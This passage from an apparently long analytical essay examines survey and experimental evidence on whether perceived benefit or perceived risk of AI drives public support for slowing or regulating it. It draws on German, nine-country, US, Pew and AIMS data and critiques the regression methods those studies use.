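Finucane and colleagues didn't measure feelings in either experiment but inferred them from the pattern of the ratings, and Efendic and colleagues say their replication doesn't establish the mechanism either. Participants may have reasoned from one attribute to the other. For example, someone who learns that the government keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant might infer that it thinks nuclear power is worth the trouble. Consistent with such reasoning, Efendic and colleagues found that the texts changed the second rating partly through their effect on the first, though the affect heuristic could produce the same result. They also raise the possibility that people hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", which would make the two questions nearly the same.

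*Will the Real Meaning of Affect Please Stand Up?*, a 2006 editorial, raises a broader objection. It argues that the evidence for emotion as the main influence on risk perception is weak if "emotion" has its ordinary meaning. On this view, the perceived severity of the consequences matters a great deal, and judging something severe is not the same as having an emotion about it. That seems particularly relevant to AI, since a person can calmly conclude that extinction would be very bad.

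The evidence still shows that information about risk often changes judgments of benefit, and vice versa. The claim that a feeling connects them is plausible but unproven. Whether the connection is a feeling matters less than it might seem for interpreting a survey, because any common source of the two ratings causes the same problem.

### How a regression can credit the wrong belief

Suppose people want AI slowed because they dislike it, and their beliefs about its risks and benefits make no difference. Suppose also that support for slowing AI correlates at 0.8 with this dislike, and that people answer survey questions about risk and benefit based on the same dislike. The benefit question is clear, so dislike accounts for 80% of the variation in the answers, and the rest is random. The risk question is vague, so dislike accounts for only 50%.

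A regression that predicts support from both ratings would then give standardised coefficients of about −0.60 for benefit and 0.19 for risk. Low expected benefit would look three times as important as risk, even though neither belief affects support. If the risk question were the clear one, risk would look three times as important as benefit, because the rating that tracks the feeling more closely gets the larger coefficient.

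Unequal questions like these are common, such as the Eurobarometer's crude question about whether GM food "poses no risk." The same problem could also have produced the Swiss finding that only changes in perceived benefit explained why supporters turned against nuclear power, if the interviews picked up changes in perceived risk less reliably.

The example is a worst case. It implies a correlation of −0.63 between the two ratings, far stronger than the −0.12 among the unhurried Australian students. A single feeling could hardly explain most of both ratings in that group unless the questions were very poor. Ratings of AI's risks and benefits are also inversely related, and the stronger that relation is in a given survey, the less can be concluded from comparing the two coefficients. The problem remains even if risk and benefit are separate beliefs that both matter. As long as they are correlated,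 measuring one badly will usually cause some of its effect to be attributed to the other.

### What would separate the two

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking several specific questions about each attribute. "How likely is AI to produce new cures in the next ten years?" is harder to answer with a general feeling than "How beneficial is AI?" Asking several questions also lets researchers estimate how reliable each scale is and correct for differences in reliability. Wording some of them in the opposite direction would help catch people who agree with everything. A separate question about how much respondents like AI would let researchers see whether expected benefit still predicts support for slowing AI among people who like it equally.

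To find out whether perceived risk or perceived benefit came first, researchers have to change each belief in randomly chosen people and measure both afterwards. They can do this in experiments on AI. In a hypothetical experiment, each extra point of perceived benefit lowers support for slowing AI by 0.1 points, and each extra point of perceived risk raises it by 0.4. A text about AI's benefits raises perceived benefit by 1.5 points but also lowers perceived risk by 0.5. Support falls by 0.35 points, and 0.2 of that comes from the change in perceived risk. Researchers who measured only perceived benefit would wrongly attribute the whole fall to it.

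The replication suggests a cleaner test of whether low expected benefit increases support for slowing AI. A text arguing that AI will do little good might lower perceived benefit and barely change perceived risk, as the low-benefit texts did for the three older technologies. If its readers supported slowing AI more than people who read something unrelated, and their ratings of risk hadn't risen, it would be hard to attribute the difference to fear. Adding a second text, about risk, would let researchers estimate the effects of perceived benefit and perceived risk separately, as long as the two texts changed the two ratings in different proportions and neither affected support in some other way, such as by changing trust in AI companies.

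## Ratings of AI's risks and benefits in Germany and in nine countries

Opinions about power stations and food preservatives may be a poor guide to opinions about AI, which is a much broader subject. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) addressed this breadth in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* by asking briefly about many possible developments. They surveyed 1,100 people from a German online panel. Each rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI will do or be in ten years.

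Respondents rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall, which Brauner and colleagues treat as its *value*. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100, with 0 as neutral. These are the average ratings for some of the statements:

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
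|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 19.7 | 5.2 | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| is humorous | −18.0 | −22.5 | −6.9 | 9.6 |
| drives cars independently | 68.9 | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 |
| creates valuable works of art | 14.8 | −11.2 | −37.6 | −16.0 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 17.6 | 49.0 | 4.8 | −22.3 |
| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 48.7 | −13.6 | −33.5 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
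| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| *Average of all 71 statements* | 12.7 | 34.7 | −5.2 | −19.7 |

People thought the statement about art described something fairly safe but nearly the most useless item on the list, and they rated it mildly negative. They thought AI more intelligent than humans would be slightly useful but risky, and rated it a little more negative. So people can dislike a prospect because they see no use in it or because they think it dangerous. Respondents gave a negative value to half of the 30 statements they rated as useful on balance.

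The ratings for catastrophe are a poor measure of *L*, the loss that a person attaches to a catastrophe. Respondents gave 27 other statements a higher risk rating than "destroys humanity", including one about AI writing the news. They also rated the destruction of humanity as slightly less negative than AI knowing their secrets (−45.7). Presumably few of them would stand by that comparison if someone pointed it out. They may have given the statement lower ratings because they thought it unlikely, or they may not have taken it seriously. On average, respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but did not expect it to destroy humanity.

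### Which developments people like

Brauner and colleagues first compared the 71 statements, using each statement's average risk and benefit ratings to predict its average value rating. The coefficients were 0.672 for benefit and −0.490 for risk. The model, which also allowed the effect of risk to depend on benefit, explained 96.5% of the variation in average value. Averaging the ratings of about 230 people per statement cancelled out most individual disagreement, so the 96.5% doesn't mean that risk and benefit almost completely determine any one person's opinion.

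The preprint's abstract gives slightly different coefficients, 0.710 and −0.504, which may come from a simpler model. Neither pair seems to be standardised, although the preprint labels the first pair that way. Across the statements, value correlated at 0.904 with benefit and −0.800 with risk. If the abstract's coefficients were standardised, these correlations would imply that risk and benefit explained more than 100% of the variation in value. The coefficients are probably ordinary slopes, in points of value per point of benefit or risk. Standardised coefficients calculated from the correlations are about 0.67 for benefit and −0.45 for risk, so benefit is still the stronger predictor. A journal published the study in 2025. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, reports that benefit was also the strongest predictor in the journal version,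 and that the two ratings together explained over 96% of the variation.

How likely respondents thought a development was had almost no relation to how positively or negatively they rated it (0.054). This is not very surprising, because an unlikely war would still be bad. Likelihood should matter much more to someone deciding whether to slow AI, since there is little reason to give up benefits to avoid something that won't happen.

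Perceived benefit is a better predictor than perceived risk of which developments people like, but risk explains much more of why they dislike the average one. Respondents rated the statements near neutral for benefit (−5.2) and well above neutral for risk (34.7). Based on the slopes from the full model, the high average risk accounts for about 17 points of the average value rating of −19.7, and the low average benefit for only 3 or 4.

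The averages depend heavily on which statements were on the list, though. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that it included many plainly negative ones, such as the one about criminals. A list with more statements about benefits such as cures, and fewer about harms such as crime, would have produced a lower average risk and a higher average benefit. The result therefore can't show why Germans feel as they do about AI in general, but it does show that risk can do the most to lower the average rating of AI even when benefit has a strong coefficient.

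### Differences between people

Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over the 15 statements and correlated the averages. Across people, risk correlated with benefit at −0.639 and with value at −0.749, while benefit and value correlated at 0.869. Participants weren't asked whether they wanted AI slowed.

These three correlations are enough to calculate standardised coefficients for a regression that predicts value from risk and benefit. Let *x* be the correlation between benefit and value, *y* the correlation between risk and value, and *z* the correlation between risk and benefit. Then

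benefit coefficient = (*x* − *y* × *z*) / (1 − *z*²)

risk coefficient = (*y* − *x* × *z*) / (1 − *z*²).

Each formula takes a predictor's correlation with value and subtracts the part due to the other predictor. The result is (0.869 − 0.479) / 0.592, or about 0.66, for benefit and (−0.749 + 0.555) / 0.592, or about −0.33, for risk.

Benefit and risk together explain 82% of the variation in value (the benefit coefficient times *x* plus the risk coefficient times *y*). Risk alone would explain *y*², or 56%, so adding benefit contributes another 26 percentage points. Benefit alone would explain *x*², or 76%, so adding risk contributes only 6 points. Either predictor could account for the remaining 50 points.

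Brauner and colleagues do not report these coefficients or shares, which are calculations from their correlations. The preprint also gives two figures for the correlation between risk and value, −0.749 in the text and −0.711 in a table. The choice makes little difference:

| | With −0.749 | With −0.711 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient for benefit | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Standardised coefficient for risk | −0.33 | −0.26 |
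| Variation explained by benefit alone | 26% | 29% |
| Variation explained by risk alone | 6% | 4% |
| Variation explained by both jointly | 50% | 46% |
| Unexplained | 18% | 20% |

Benefit explains more of the variation than risk in both columns, but the share they explain jointly is the largest. If all of that joint share came from risk, risk would explain 56% of the variation and benefit 26%. If it all came from benefit, benefit would explain 76% and risk 6%. The correlations don't show how to divide the joint share, so the claim that benefit matters more rests on the smaller part of the variation that only one of the two explains.

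Age and familiarity with technology explain very little of the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Older people saw more risk in AI and less benefit, but these correlations were weak (0.197 and −0.182), and age alone would produce a correlation between risk and benefit of only about −0.04. People who felt better prepared to use AI saw slightly more benefit and slightly less risk.

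Part of the overlap must come from the design. Someone who drew the statements about warfare and criminals would have gloomier averages than someone who drew those about health and jokes, even if their opinions were identical. Speed may also have contributed. The median respondent took 9.8 minutes to complete 75 ratings of AI and several other questionnaires, so each rating took less than eight seconds on average, not much longer than Finucane and colleagues allowed students under time pressure.

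### Whether "useful" and "positive" are the same judgment

The most serious objection to the result is that "useful" is close in meaning to "positive". Most people would give much the same answer whether they were asked if a new medicine is useful or if it is a good thing. "Risky" is further from "negative", since people can call skiing or surgery risky and still view it positively. Perceived benefit would then predict perceived value better than perceived risk does just because the benefit question is closer in meaning to the value question.

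The correlations are roughly what they would be if each person had one overall opinion of AI, which the value rating measured accurately, and gave a noisier version of it when asked about usefulness or risk. The correlation between risk and benefit would then equal the product of their correlations with value, which is −0.749 × 0.869, or −0.65. The actual figure is −0.64. Using the table's correlation for risk and value instead gives a prediction of −0.62.

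So the differences between people closely match what we would expect if both ratings came from a single opinion, as the affect heuristic implies. Beliefs about risk and benefit that separately shape value could also produce the same three numbers by coincidence. But because a single opinion could explain both ratings, the larger coefficient for benefit is weak evidence that people's expectations of benefit determine what they think of AI.

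The same check fails across statements rather than people. The product of the two correlations with value is −0.72, but the actual correlation between risk and benefit is only −0.52. People evidently can tell risk from benefit when they compare developments as different as AI that paints and AI that is smarter than everyone. Averaging a person's ratings over 15 assorted statements hides most of those distinctions, so the averages are closer to measures of how much the person likes or dislikes AI in general. Asking each person about the risks and benefits of one specific development might separate the two beliefs better.

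Brauner and colleagues conclude that demonstrating AI's benefits is key to more positive attitudes, and that managing its risks is also crucial. Their data can't establish that demonstrating benefits improves attitudes, since nobody in the survey learned anything new about the benefits. Brauner told Dolan that the finding about benefits was controversial, given the real dangers of data breaches and false information.

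### From value to policy

Even if benefit did determine value, how people value AI is different from what policy they want. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) point out in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, that researchers often use words such as "attitude" and "acceptance" interchangeably, although an attitude is an evaluation and acceptance is a willingness to use something. A wish to slow AI is different from both. Someone might think criminal misuse of AI is terrible and want better policing, but no change to the pace of development. Or they might like the idea of AI doctors but want companies to test them for another two years.

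The German survey question closest to policy asked people to choose the main focus for governing AI. Human control and supervision was the most common choice (45.3%), followed by transparency (13.0%) and data protection (11.7%). Slower development was not an option. A person who cares most about human control might well support slowing AI, but might equally be satisfied with a rule requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis.

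Biały and colleagues also found that the empirical studies almost never covered artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. People who fear extinction worry about these systems or the ones that could follow them. Research on attitudes to today's applications may therefore be more informative about expected benefits and ordinary harms than about catastrophe.

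The German findings may not hold in other countries. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) used similar short statements to compare Germany with China. In his interview with Dolan, Brauner described a small comparison of German and Chinese students, who differed in both their ratings and how they weighed risk against benefit, but he warned that the sample was not representative.

### Separate scales in nine countries

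Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 adults online between January and March 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated four statements about AI's expected benefits to society and four about its expected risks, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers had developed these scales in earlier work on AI in public deliberation and election campaigns.

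The benefit statements were that AI will bring significant economic growth to the respondent's country, help governments plan and manage crises, help political parties communicate with voters, and help humanity deal with existential threats. The risk statements were that AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment, that people risk losing control over their lives as AI makes more decisions, that AI will help parties manipulate voters, and that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity.

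Separate scales for risk and benefit can distinguish people who expect much of both from people who expect little of either. In a survey on regulation described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents instead used a single scale from 1 to 7 to say whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society. Someone who expects both a cure for cancer and mass unemployment would probably choose the middle, and so would someone who expects AI to change very little.

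Jungherr and colleagues report these averages:

| Country | Benefits | Risks | Unchecked AI could pose existential threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.24 | 4.56 | 4.89 |
| Taiwan | 5.00 | 5.12 | 5.33 |
| Spain | 4.69 | 5.28 | 5.40 |
| United States | 4.55 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| Italy | 4.45 | 4.99 | 4.85 |
| United Kingdom | 4.37 | 5.39 | 5.60 |
| Germany | 4.25 | 4.91 | 5.03 |
| France | 4.25 | 5.43 | 5.65 |
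| Finland | 4.11 | 5.07 | 5.54 |

In every country except China, people agreed more with statements about AI's risks than with statements about its benefits. But the average benefit rating was above the midpoint of 4 in all nine countries, so the typical respondent mildly expected AI to do some good. That makes it harder to argue that support for slowing AI is high because most people expect no benefit from it. People could still expect some benefit but consider it too small, and agreeing that AI will help the economy doesn't show how much help a person expects.

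Many people also had no clear view of the benefits. In the United States, about 30% did not answer all four benefit questions, compared with 23% for the risk questions. Being unsure what good AI will do is different from expecting it to do none, but a poll with no "don't know" option would force unsure people to pick a side.

In seven of the nine countries, people agreed more with the statement about existential threats than with any other risk statement. But its wording made it easy to agree with, so this result supports the catastrophe explanation less than it seems to. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could strongly agree that *unchecked* AI *could* threaten humanity. Like the Eurobarometer's question on the risk of GM food, the statement doesn't measure how likely people think a disaster is.

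The scales have other weaknesses. The risk scale combines existential threats with ordinary harms such as unemployment. The benefit scale leaves out medicine, which Germans in Brauner's survey rated among AI's most useful applications, and has no statement about personal benefit. Neither scale has reverse-worded statements to detect people who agree with every statement.

### Risk, benefit and military AI

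Jungherr and colleagues do not report the correlation between the two scales, but the risk scale's variance inflation factor of 1.18 limits how large it can be. This statistic measures how well the other predictors in a regression jointly predict one of them, and 1.18 means that they explained about 15% of the variation in perceived risk. The benefit scale was one of those predictors, so its correlation with the risk scale can't have been much more than 0.39 in either direction. That is far weaker than the −0.639 across people in Germany, which makes a comparison of the two scales' regression coefficients more trustworthy.

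The outcome in this study was support for six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units with no human involved. Respondents rated how appropriate each use was from 1 to 7. The regression controlled for several other factors, including attitudes to military force and lethal machines, trust in major powers, age, gender and education.

Each extra point of perceived benefit was associated with 0.45 points more support, making benefit the strongest attitude in the model. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support, although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted less support. They also report coefficients of 0.63 for benefit and 0.13 for risk as standardised, but they standardised only the predictors. With support standardised too, the coefficients are about 0.49 and 0.10. Benefit was also the strongest predictor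 of support for the fully autonomous defence system, and perceived risk still had a positive coefficient.

In one respect, this is better evidence than the German result that expected benefit matters. "AI will help the economy grow" and "the military should use AI to choose targets" are clearly different judgments, so the coefficient can't come from asking nearly the same question twice. The benefit scale was somewhat more reliable than the risk scale (0.86 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect), but that difference is too small to explain why the coefficient for benefit was five times as large. General enthusiasm for AI could still explain both the expected benefits and the support, since the survey didn't separately measure how much people liked AI.

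The positive coefficient for risk is harder to explain. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may want their own armed forces to have it because an enemy will. Or a high risk score may partly reflect a belief that AI is important, since some people see it as both very promising and very dangerous. The German data weakly support this second explanation, as people who thought the 71 developments more likely also saw slightly more risk and slightly more benefit in them. But a tendency to choose high numbers could produce the same pattern in both surveys.

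If the first suggestion is right, support for military AI is a particularly poor proxy for views on slowing AI. Fear of AI could lead someone to want their country's army to have it for as long as rival armies do, and also to want every country to slow down together. To find out how perceived risk relates to support for slowing, researchers have to ask about slowing directly, as they did in the American survey analysed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025).

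## Perceived benefit and support for regulating AI in the United States

Support for regulating AI is closer to support for slowing it than approval of military AI is, since regulation at least restricts what companies can do. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff et al., 2022) examined whether support for regulation depends on how much benefit people expect from AI.

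A May 2021 online survey of 3,524 US adults used quotas to match the population on age, gender, race and region. Respondents first read a definition of AI, with examples such as diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam and predicting what people will buy. They then used five-point scales to say whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, whether it should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed" and whether it should be "regulated by the government". The last two questions distinguish people who want somebody to oversee AI from people who want the government to do it. Respondents also answered all five questions about three of six specific applications, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, after reading two sentences about the possible benefits and harms of each.

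About 45% of respondents expected AI to benefit them, and about 45% expected it to benefit society. Average ratings of personal and societal benefit also did not differ significantly in any of the applications. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that the public sees little distinction between the two, which is surprising because people worry much more about AI's effect on employment in general than about their own jobs. But similar averages don't show that each person rated both the same. The averages would also match if half the respondents expected AI to help only them and the other half expected it to help only society.

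### Fitting the model with and without benefit

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions fitted together. A variable can be the outcome of one regression and a predictor in another, so perceived benefit can depend on a person's age and also affect their support for AI. The researchers decide beforehand which variables may affect which, and these possible effects are called *paths*. A computer then finds the path strengths that best reproduce the correlations in the data. If being one age group older lowers perceived benefit by 0.2 points, and each point of perceived benefit raises support by 0.5 points, then being one age group older lowers support by 0.1 points through perceived benefit, in addition to any direct effect.

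In this model, background characteristics such as age, income and politics can affect both perceived benefit and support. So can four "cultural values" (individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism, or distrust of new technology). Perceived personal and societal benefit can each affect support for using, managing and regulating AI, which makes six paths from benefit to support. To test whether these paths mattered, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues refitted the model with all six fixed at zero. In a separate test, they restored the six paths and removed those from the cultural values. The table shows the share of variation that each version explained.

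| | Full model | No paths from benefit to support | No paths from cultural values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for using AI | 0.470 | 0.774 | 0.461 |
| Support for careful management | 0.235 | 0.220 | 0.090 |
| Support for government regulation | 0.201 | 0.190 | 0.084 |
| Perceived personal benefit | 0.274 | 0.552 | 0.134 |
| Perceived societal benefit | 0.262 | 0.544 | 0.110 |

In the full model, people who expected more benefit from AI were much more likely to support using it, but perceived benefit had far less effect on whether they wanted it managed or regulated. Results were generally similar across the six applications. The full model explained 20.1% of the variation in support for regulation. It explained 19.0% without the benefit paths and 8.4% without the cultural values.

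These differences need careful reading, because the share of variation explained in support for use rises from 47.0% to 77.4% when the benefit paths are removed. An ordinary regression can never explain more variation in the same data after losing a predictor, so the change can't be the share that benefit accounted for.

This probably happened because perceived benefit and support for use were closely correlated. Without the benefit paths, the model could reproduce that correlation only through stronger effects of background characteristics and cultural values on both variables. That would explain why the share for perceived benefit also doubles. The highest correlation that shared causes can produce between two variables is the square root of the product of the shares of their variance that those causes explain. With shares of 0.274 and 0.470, the maximum is about 0.36, and with shares of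 0.552 and 0.774 it is about 0.65.

The two figures for regulation come from the same pair of models, so the fall of 1.1 percentage points doesn't measure benefit's contribution either. It is still reasonable to think the contribution was small. If perceived benefit had been closely related to support for regulation, removing the paths would probably have moved the figure substantially, up or down. Two ordinary regressions predicting support for regulation, one with the benefit ratings and one without, would have shown the contribution more clearly.

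O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe the evidence that benefit affects any of the three kinds of support as mild. They also advise caution about the explained share for use, because the full model did not reproduce the variation in support for use well. Their model assumes that benefit affects support and not the reverse, but they note that models with different assumptions could fit the data equally well.

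The wording of the questions may also partly explain why perceived benefit correlated more strongly with support for using AI than with support for regulating it. Answers about whether AI should be used were very similar to answers about whether it would be beneficial, so the two questions may have measured nearly the same opinion, as "useful" and "positive" may have in the German survey. Whether the government should regulate AI is a separate question, and that alone would weaken its correlation with perceived benefit.

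### Groups that expected less and wanted less regulation

Older and more conservative respondents saw less benefit in AI and were less supportive of its use, but they were also less supportive of government regulation. People with higher incomes, city residents and people with analytical jobs saw more personal benefit and were more likely to want AI managed and regulated. These patterns are the opposite of what the low-benefit explanation would predict if support for regulation worked like support for slowing AI.

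Views of government probably explain some of this. A conservative who sees no use for AI may still oppose federal regulation of it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that support for governing AI was more strongly related to political orientation and individualism, which reflect people's general views on regulation, than to expected benefit. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of a 2023 German survey, found that support for legal requirements on AI also depended strongly on political alignment, and on whether people thought current policy was adequate.

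Better data on support for slowing AI would not remove this complication, because a pause or ban also needs an enforcer, usually a government. Someone might want AI slowed in principle but oppose every law that would do it. This is one reason to include trust in government among the predictors of support for slowing, as *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* does.

### How far regulation can stand in for slowing

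Much regulation would not delay AI, so people can support it without giving up the benefit they expect. Someone who expects a great deal from AI may want it to work well and therefore support some rules, such as one requiring doctors to check its diagnoses, more strongly than someone who expects nothing from it.

A weak overall relation could therefore result from two stronger ones in opposite directions. Suppose half of respondents think regulation would delay AI, and each extra point of perceived benefit lowers their support for regulation by 0.3 points. The other half think regulation would make AI more reliable, and each extra point raises their support by 0.3 points. Across the whole sample, perceived benefit would seem to make no difference to support. The survey had no question about what people thought regulation would do, so its results can't rule this out.

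The study also didn't ask how risky people thought AI was, so it can't compare the low-benefit explanation with the catastrophe explanation. The closest questions were those on techno-scepticism, which included statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", but they were about technology in general.

Leaving out perceived risk could also have distorted the result for benefit. Suppose the true standardised coefficients for support for regulation are −0.2 for perceived benefit and 0.4 for perceived risk. If people who expect more benefit also tend to see more risk, with a correlation of 0.5, then benefit's correlation with support for regulation is −0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5, or zero. A survey without a risk question would then show no effect of benefit. If the correlation between risk and benefit is −0.5 instead, benefit's correlation with support is −0.4, and the effect of benefit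 looks twice as large as it is.

In the German ratings of AI, risk and benefit had a strong negative correlation. If the same was true of Americans in 2021, the lack of a risk question should have made low benefit look more important than it was, yet it still looked unimportant. This makes the result harder to dismiss as evidence against the low-benefit explanation, at least for regulation.

### Technology students

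O'Shaughnessy and colleagues put the same questions to 425 students finishing a graduate course on AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The researchers call these students experts. Most had worked in computing or another technical field, though only about 12% worked directly on AI. On the five-point scales, the students rated AI's benefit to themselves 1.04 points higher than the public did and its benefit to society 0.82 points higher. Their support for using AI was 1.17 points higher. Yet their support for government regulation differed from the public's by only 0.02 points, and their support for careful management was 0.28 points higher.

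This is weaker evidence than it first appears that expected benefit has little to do with support for regulation, because the students also differed from the public in other ways. They were younger, more liberal and better paid, they more often lived in cities, and nearly all had analytical jobs. Among the public, each of those characteristics predicted more support for regulation. Since the students wanted no more regulation than the public did, something may have lowered their support, possibly their high expected benefit or their lower techno-scepticism. The student sample was too small for the full model, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues could not separate these influences.

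The students distinguished between applications more than the public did. They overwhelmingly supported AI in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars but were wary of it in policing and weapons. In those two areas, they were also much more likely than the public to want government regulation. So across applications, disapproval of a use can go together with support for regulating it. This fits the low-benefit explanation, but concern about ordinary harms explains it at least as well, because the text on predictive policing mentioned extra arrests in minority neighbourhoods and the text on weapons mentioned a reckless arms race.

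### The public and AI experts after ChatGPT

All these answers date from about 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few people in 2021 had held a conversation with an AI system, and someone who judged AI's benefits by spam filters and shopping recommendations might have answered quite differently a few years later.

Americans' support for regulating AI was already growing before ChatGPT's release. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which it rose from 57% in 2020 to 66% in October 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023, before and after the release. Officials' support for regulating AI differed by political party and was higher in 2023. Their expectations of AI's effect on local jobs and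 incomes also seem to have worsened. Low expected benefit could explain both changes, but so could fear of unemployment.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, repeated the comparison of experts and the public in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports separate surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Pew recruited the public by randomly sampling home addresses, a better method than online quotas. It found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences, so they were closer to AI research than most of the Georgia Tech students. The expert results represent only those who replied.

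These are some of the results, including several from the chapter *2. Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025):

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 43% | 15% |
| Unsure which is more likely | 33% | 9% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
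| More worried that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | about 60% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Very or extremely concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Very or extremely concerned about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |

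The experts were about three times as likely as the public to expect a personal benefit from AI, and nearly as likely to worry about too little regulation. Since 76% of the experts expected to benefit and 56% worried about too little regulation, at least 32% must have done both. Low expected benefit can't explain why those experts want more regulation.

Experts worried as much as the public about some ordinary harms, including inaccurate information and bias, and more than half of each group wanted stronger rules. Concern about these harms may be a common reason for wanting them, but Pew's published figures don't show whether the experts who worried most about false information were also the ones who wanted more regulation.

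The low figures for the public also need careful interpretation, because Pew's question about personal effects asked people to weigh benefit against harm. The 43% who answered "harm" may include people who expect a large benefit but an even larger harm. Another third were unsure, which doesn't mean they expect little benefit.

Pew's results also help separate opinions about AI from opinions about government. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, 70% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54% on the Democratic side. The two sides were about equally likely to lack confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly (60% and 59%). Majorities on both sides worried about too little regulation, 64% on the Democratic side and 55% on the Republican side. The partisan gap therefore seems to have more to do with trust in the government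 than with trust in the companies.

### Support for further development

Asking about AI development without mentioning government avoids some of this difficulty. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked 1,330 US adults in May 2024 how far they opposed or supported "the further development of artificial intelligence", on a scale from 1 to 7. They also asked whether the benefits of further development outweighed the risks, and how worried people were about eight possible outcomes, which ranged from faked election photos to conscious robots but did not include human extinction.

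Palm and colleagues used the same predictors for each of these outcomes. Each coefficient below is the difference in the outcome, on a seven-point scale, for a one-unit difference in one predictor, with the other predictors held fixed.

| Predictor | Support for development | Benefits outweigh risks | Concern about outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a tool such as ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.65 | −0.26 |
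| Trust in science | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Belief in freedom for Silicon Valley innovators | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.17 |
| Belief that scientists should understand all problems first | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.22 |
| Being a woman | −0.36 | −0.28 | 0.27 |

(The question about ChatGPT asked how often people used such tools, and it isn't clear whether the coefficient compares users with everyone else or represents one step up in frequency.)

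Identifying as a Republican or a Democrat did not significantly predict support for development. This fits the idea that politics affects attitudes to regulation mainly through views of government. The result is not conclusive, because the regression controlled for people's views on how much freedom Silicon Valley should have, and those views may account for some of the difference between the parties.

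Each predictor in the table has coefficients of the same sign for support for AI development and for the belief that benefits outweigh risks, and for most predictors the two coefficients are similar in size. We would expect this pattern if people support AI development because they think it does more good than harm, but also if a general liking for technology produces both answers. Palm and colleagues treated the balance of benefit and risk as something to explain, and did not test whether it predicted support for development. Even that test would not have shown whether perceived benefit or perceived risk was responsible, since a single scale combined them.

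Opposing further development is also a stronger position than wanting it slowed. A person who wants a two-year pause and then a cautious restart supports further development, and could truthfully choose a high number on the scale. The statement closest to slowing in this survey was that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise "before releasing more AI applications". Taken literally, that would mean a very long wait, yet people who strongly agreed with it were only slightly less supportive of development than people who strongly disagreed. The coefficient of −0.07 implies a gap of about 0.4 points between the two ends of the scale, with the other predictors held fixed. The true gap may be larger, because some respondents tend to agree with any statement. But many people evidently supported both developing AI further and having scientists understand the problems before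 more of it is released.

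## Perceived risk and support for slowing AI in the AIMS survey

In its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, asked people directly whether they wanted AI slowed and asked enough about their beliefs to suggest why. Few surveys do both. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Justin Bullock and colleagues analysed a special edition of the survey, which 1,099 US adults took online between May and July 2023. The sample matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. A few months before the survey, more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some large AI systems.

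Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and Bullock and colleagues combined ten of them into three scales:

| Scale | Statement, in brief | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Supports public campaigns to slow AI | 4.88 |
| | Supports government regulation that slows AI | 4.90 |
| | Opposes government regulation that slows AI | 3.40 |
| Bans | Ban AI that is generally intelligent and smarter than humans | 4.66 |
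| | Ban data centres big enough to train AI smarter than humans | 4.64 |
| | Ban the development of sentient AI | 4.82 |
| Perceived risk | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 3.86 |
| | AI may harm me personally | 4.39 |
| | AI may harm people in the USA | 4.94 |
| | AI may harm future generations | 5.07 |

They reversed the answers to the statement about opposing regulation before averaging, which gives the slowing scale an average of 4.79. (The survey defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences.)

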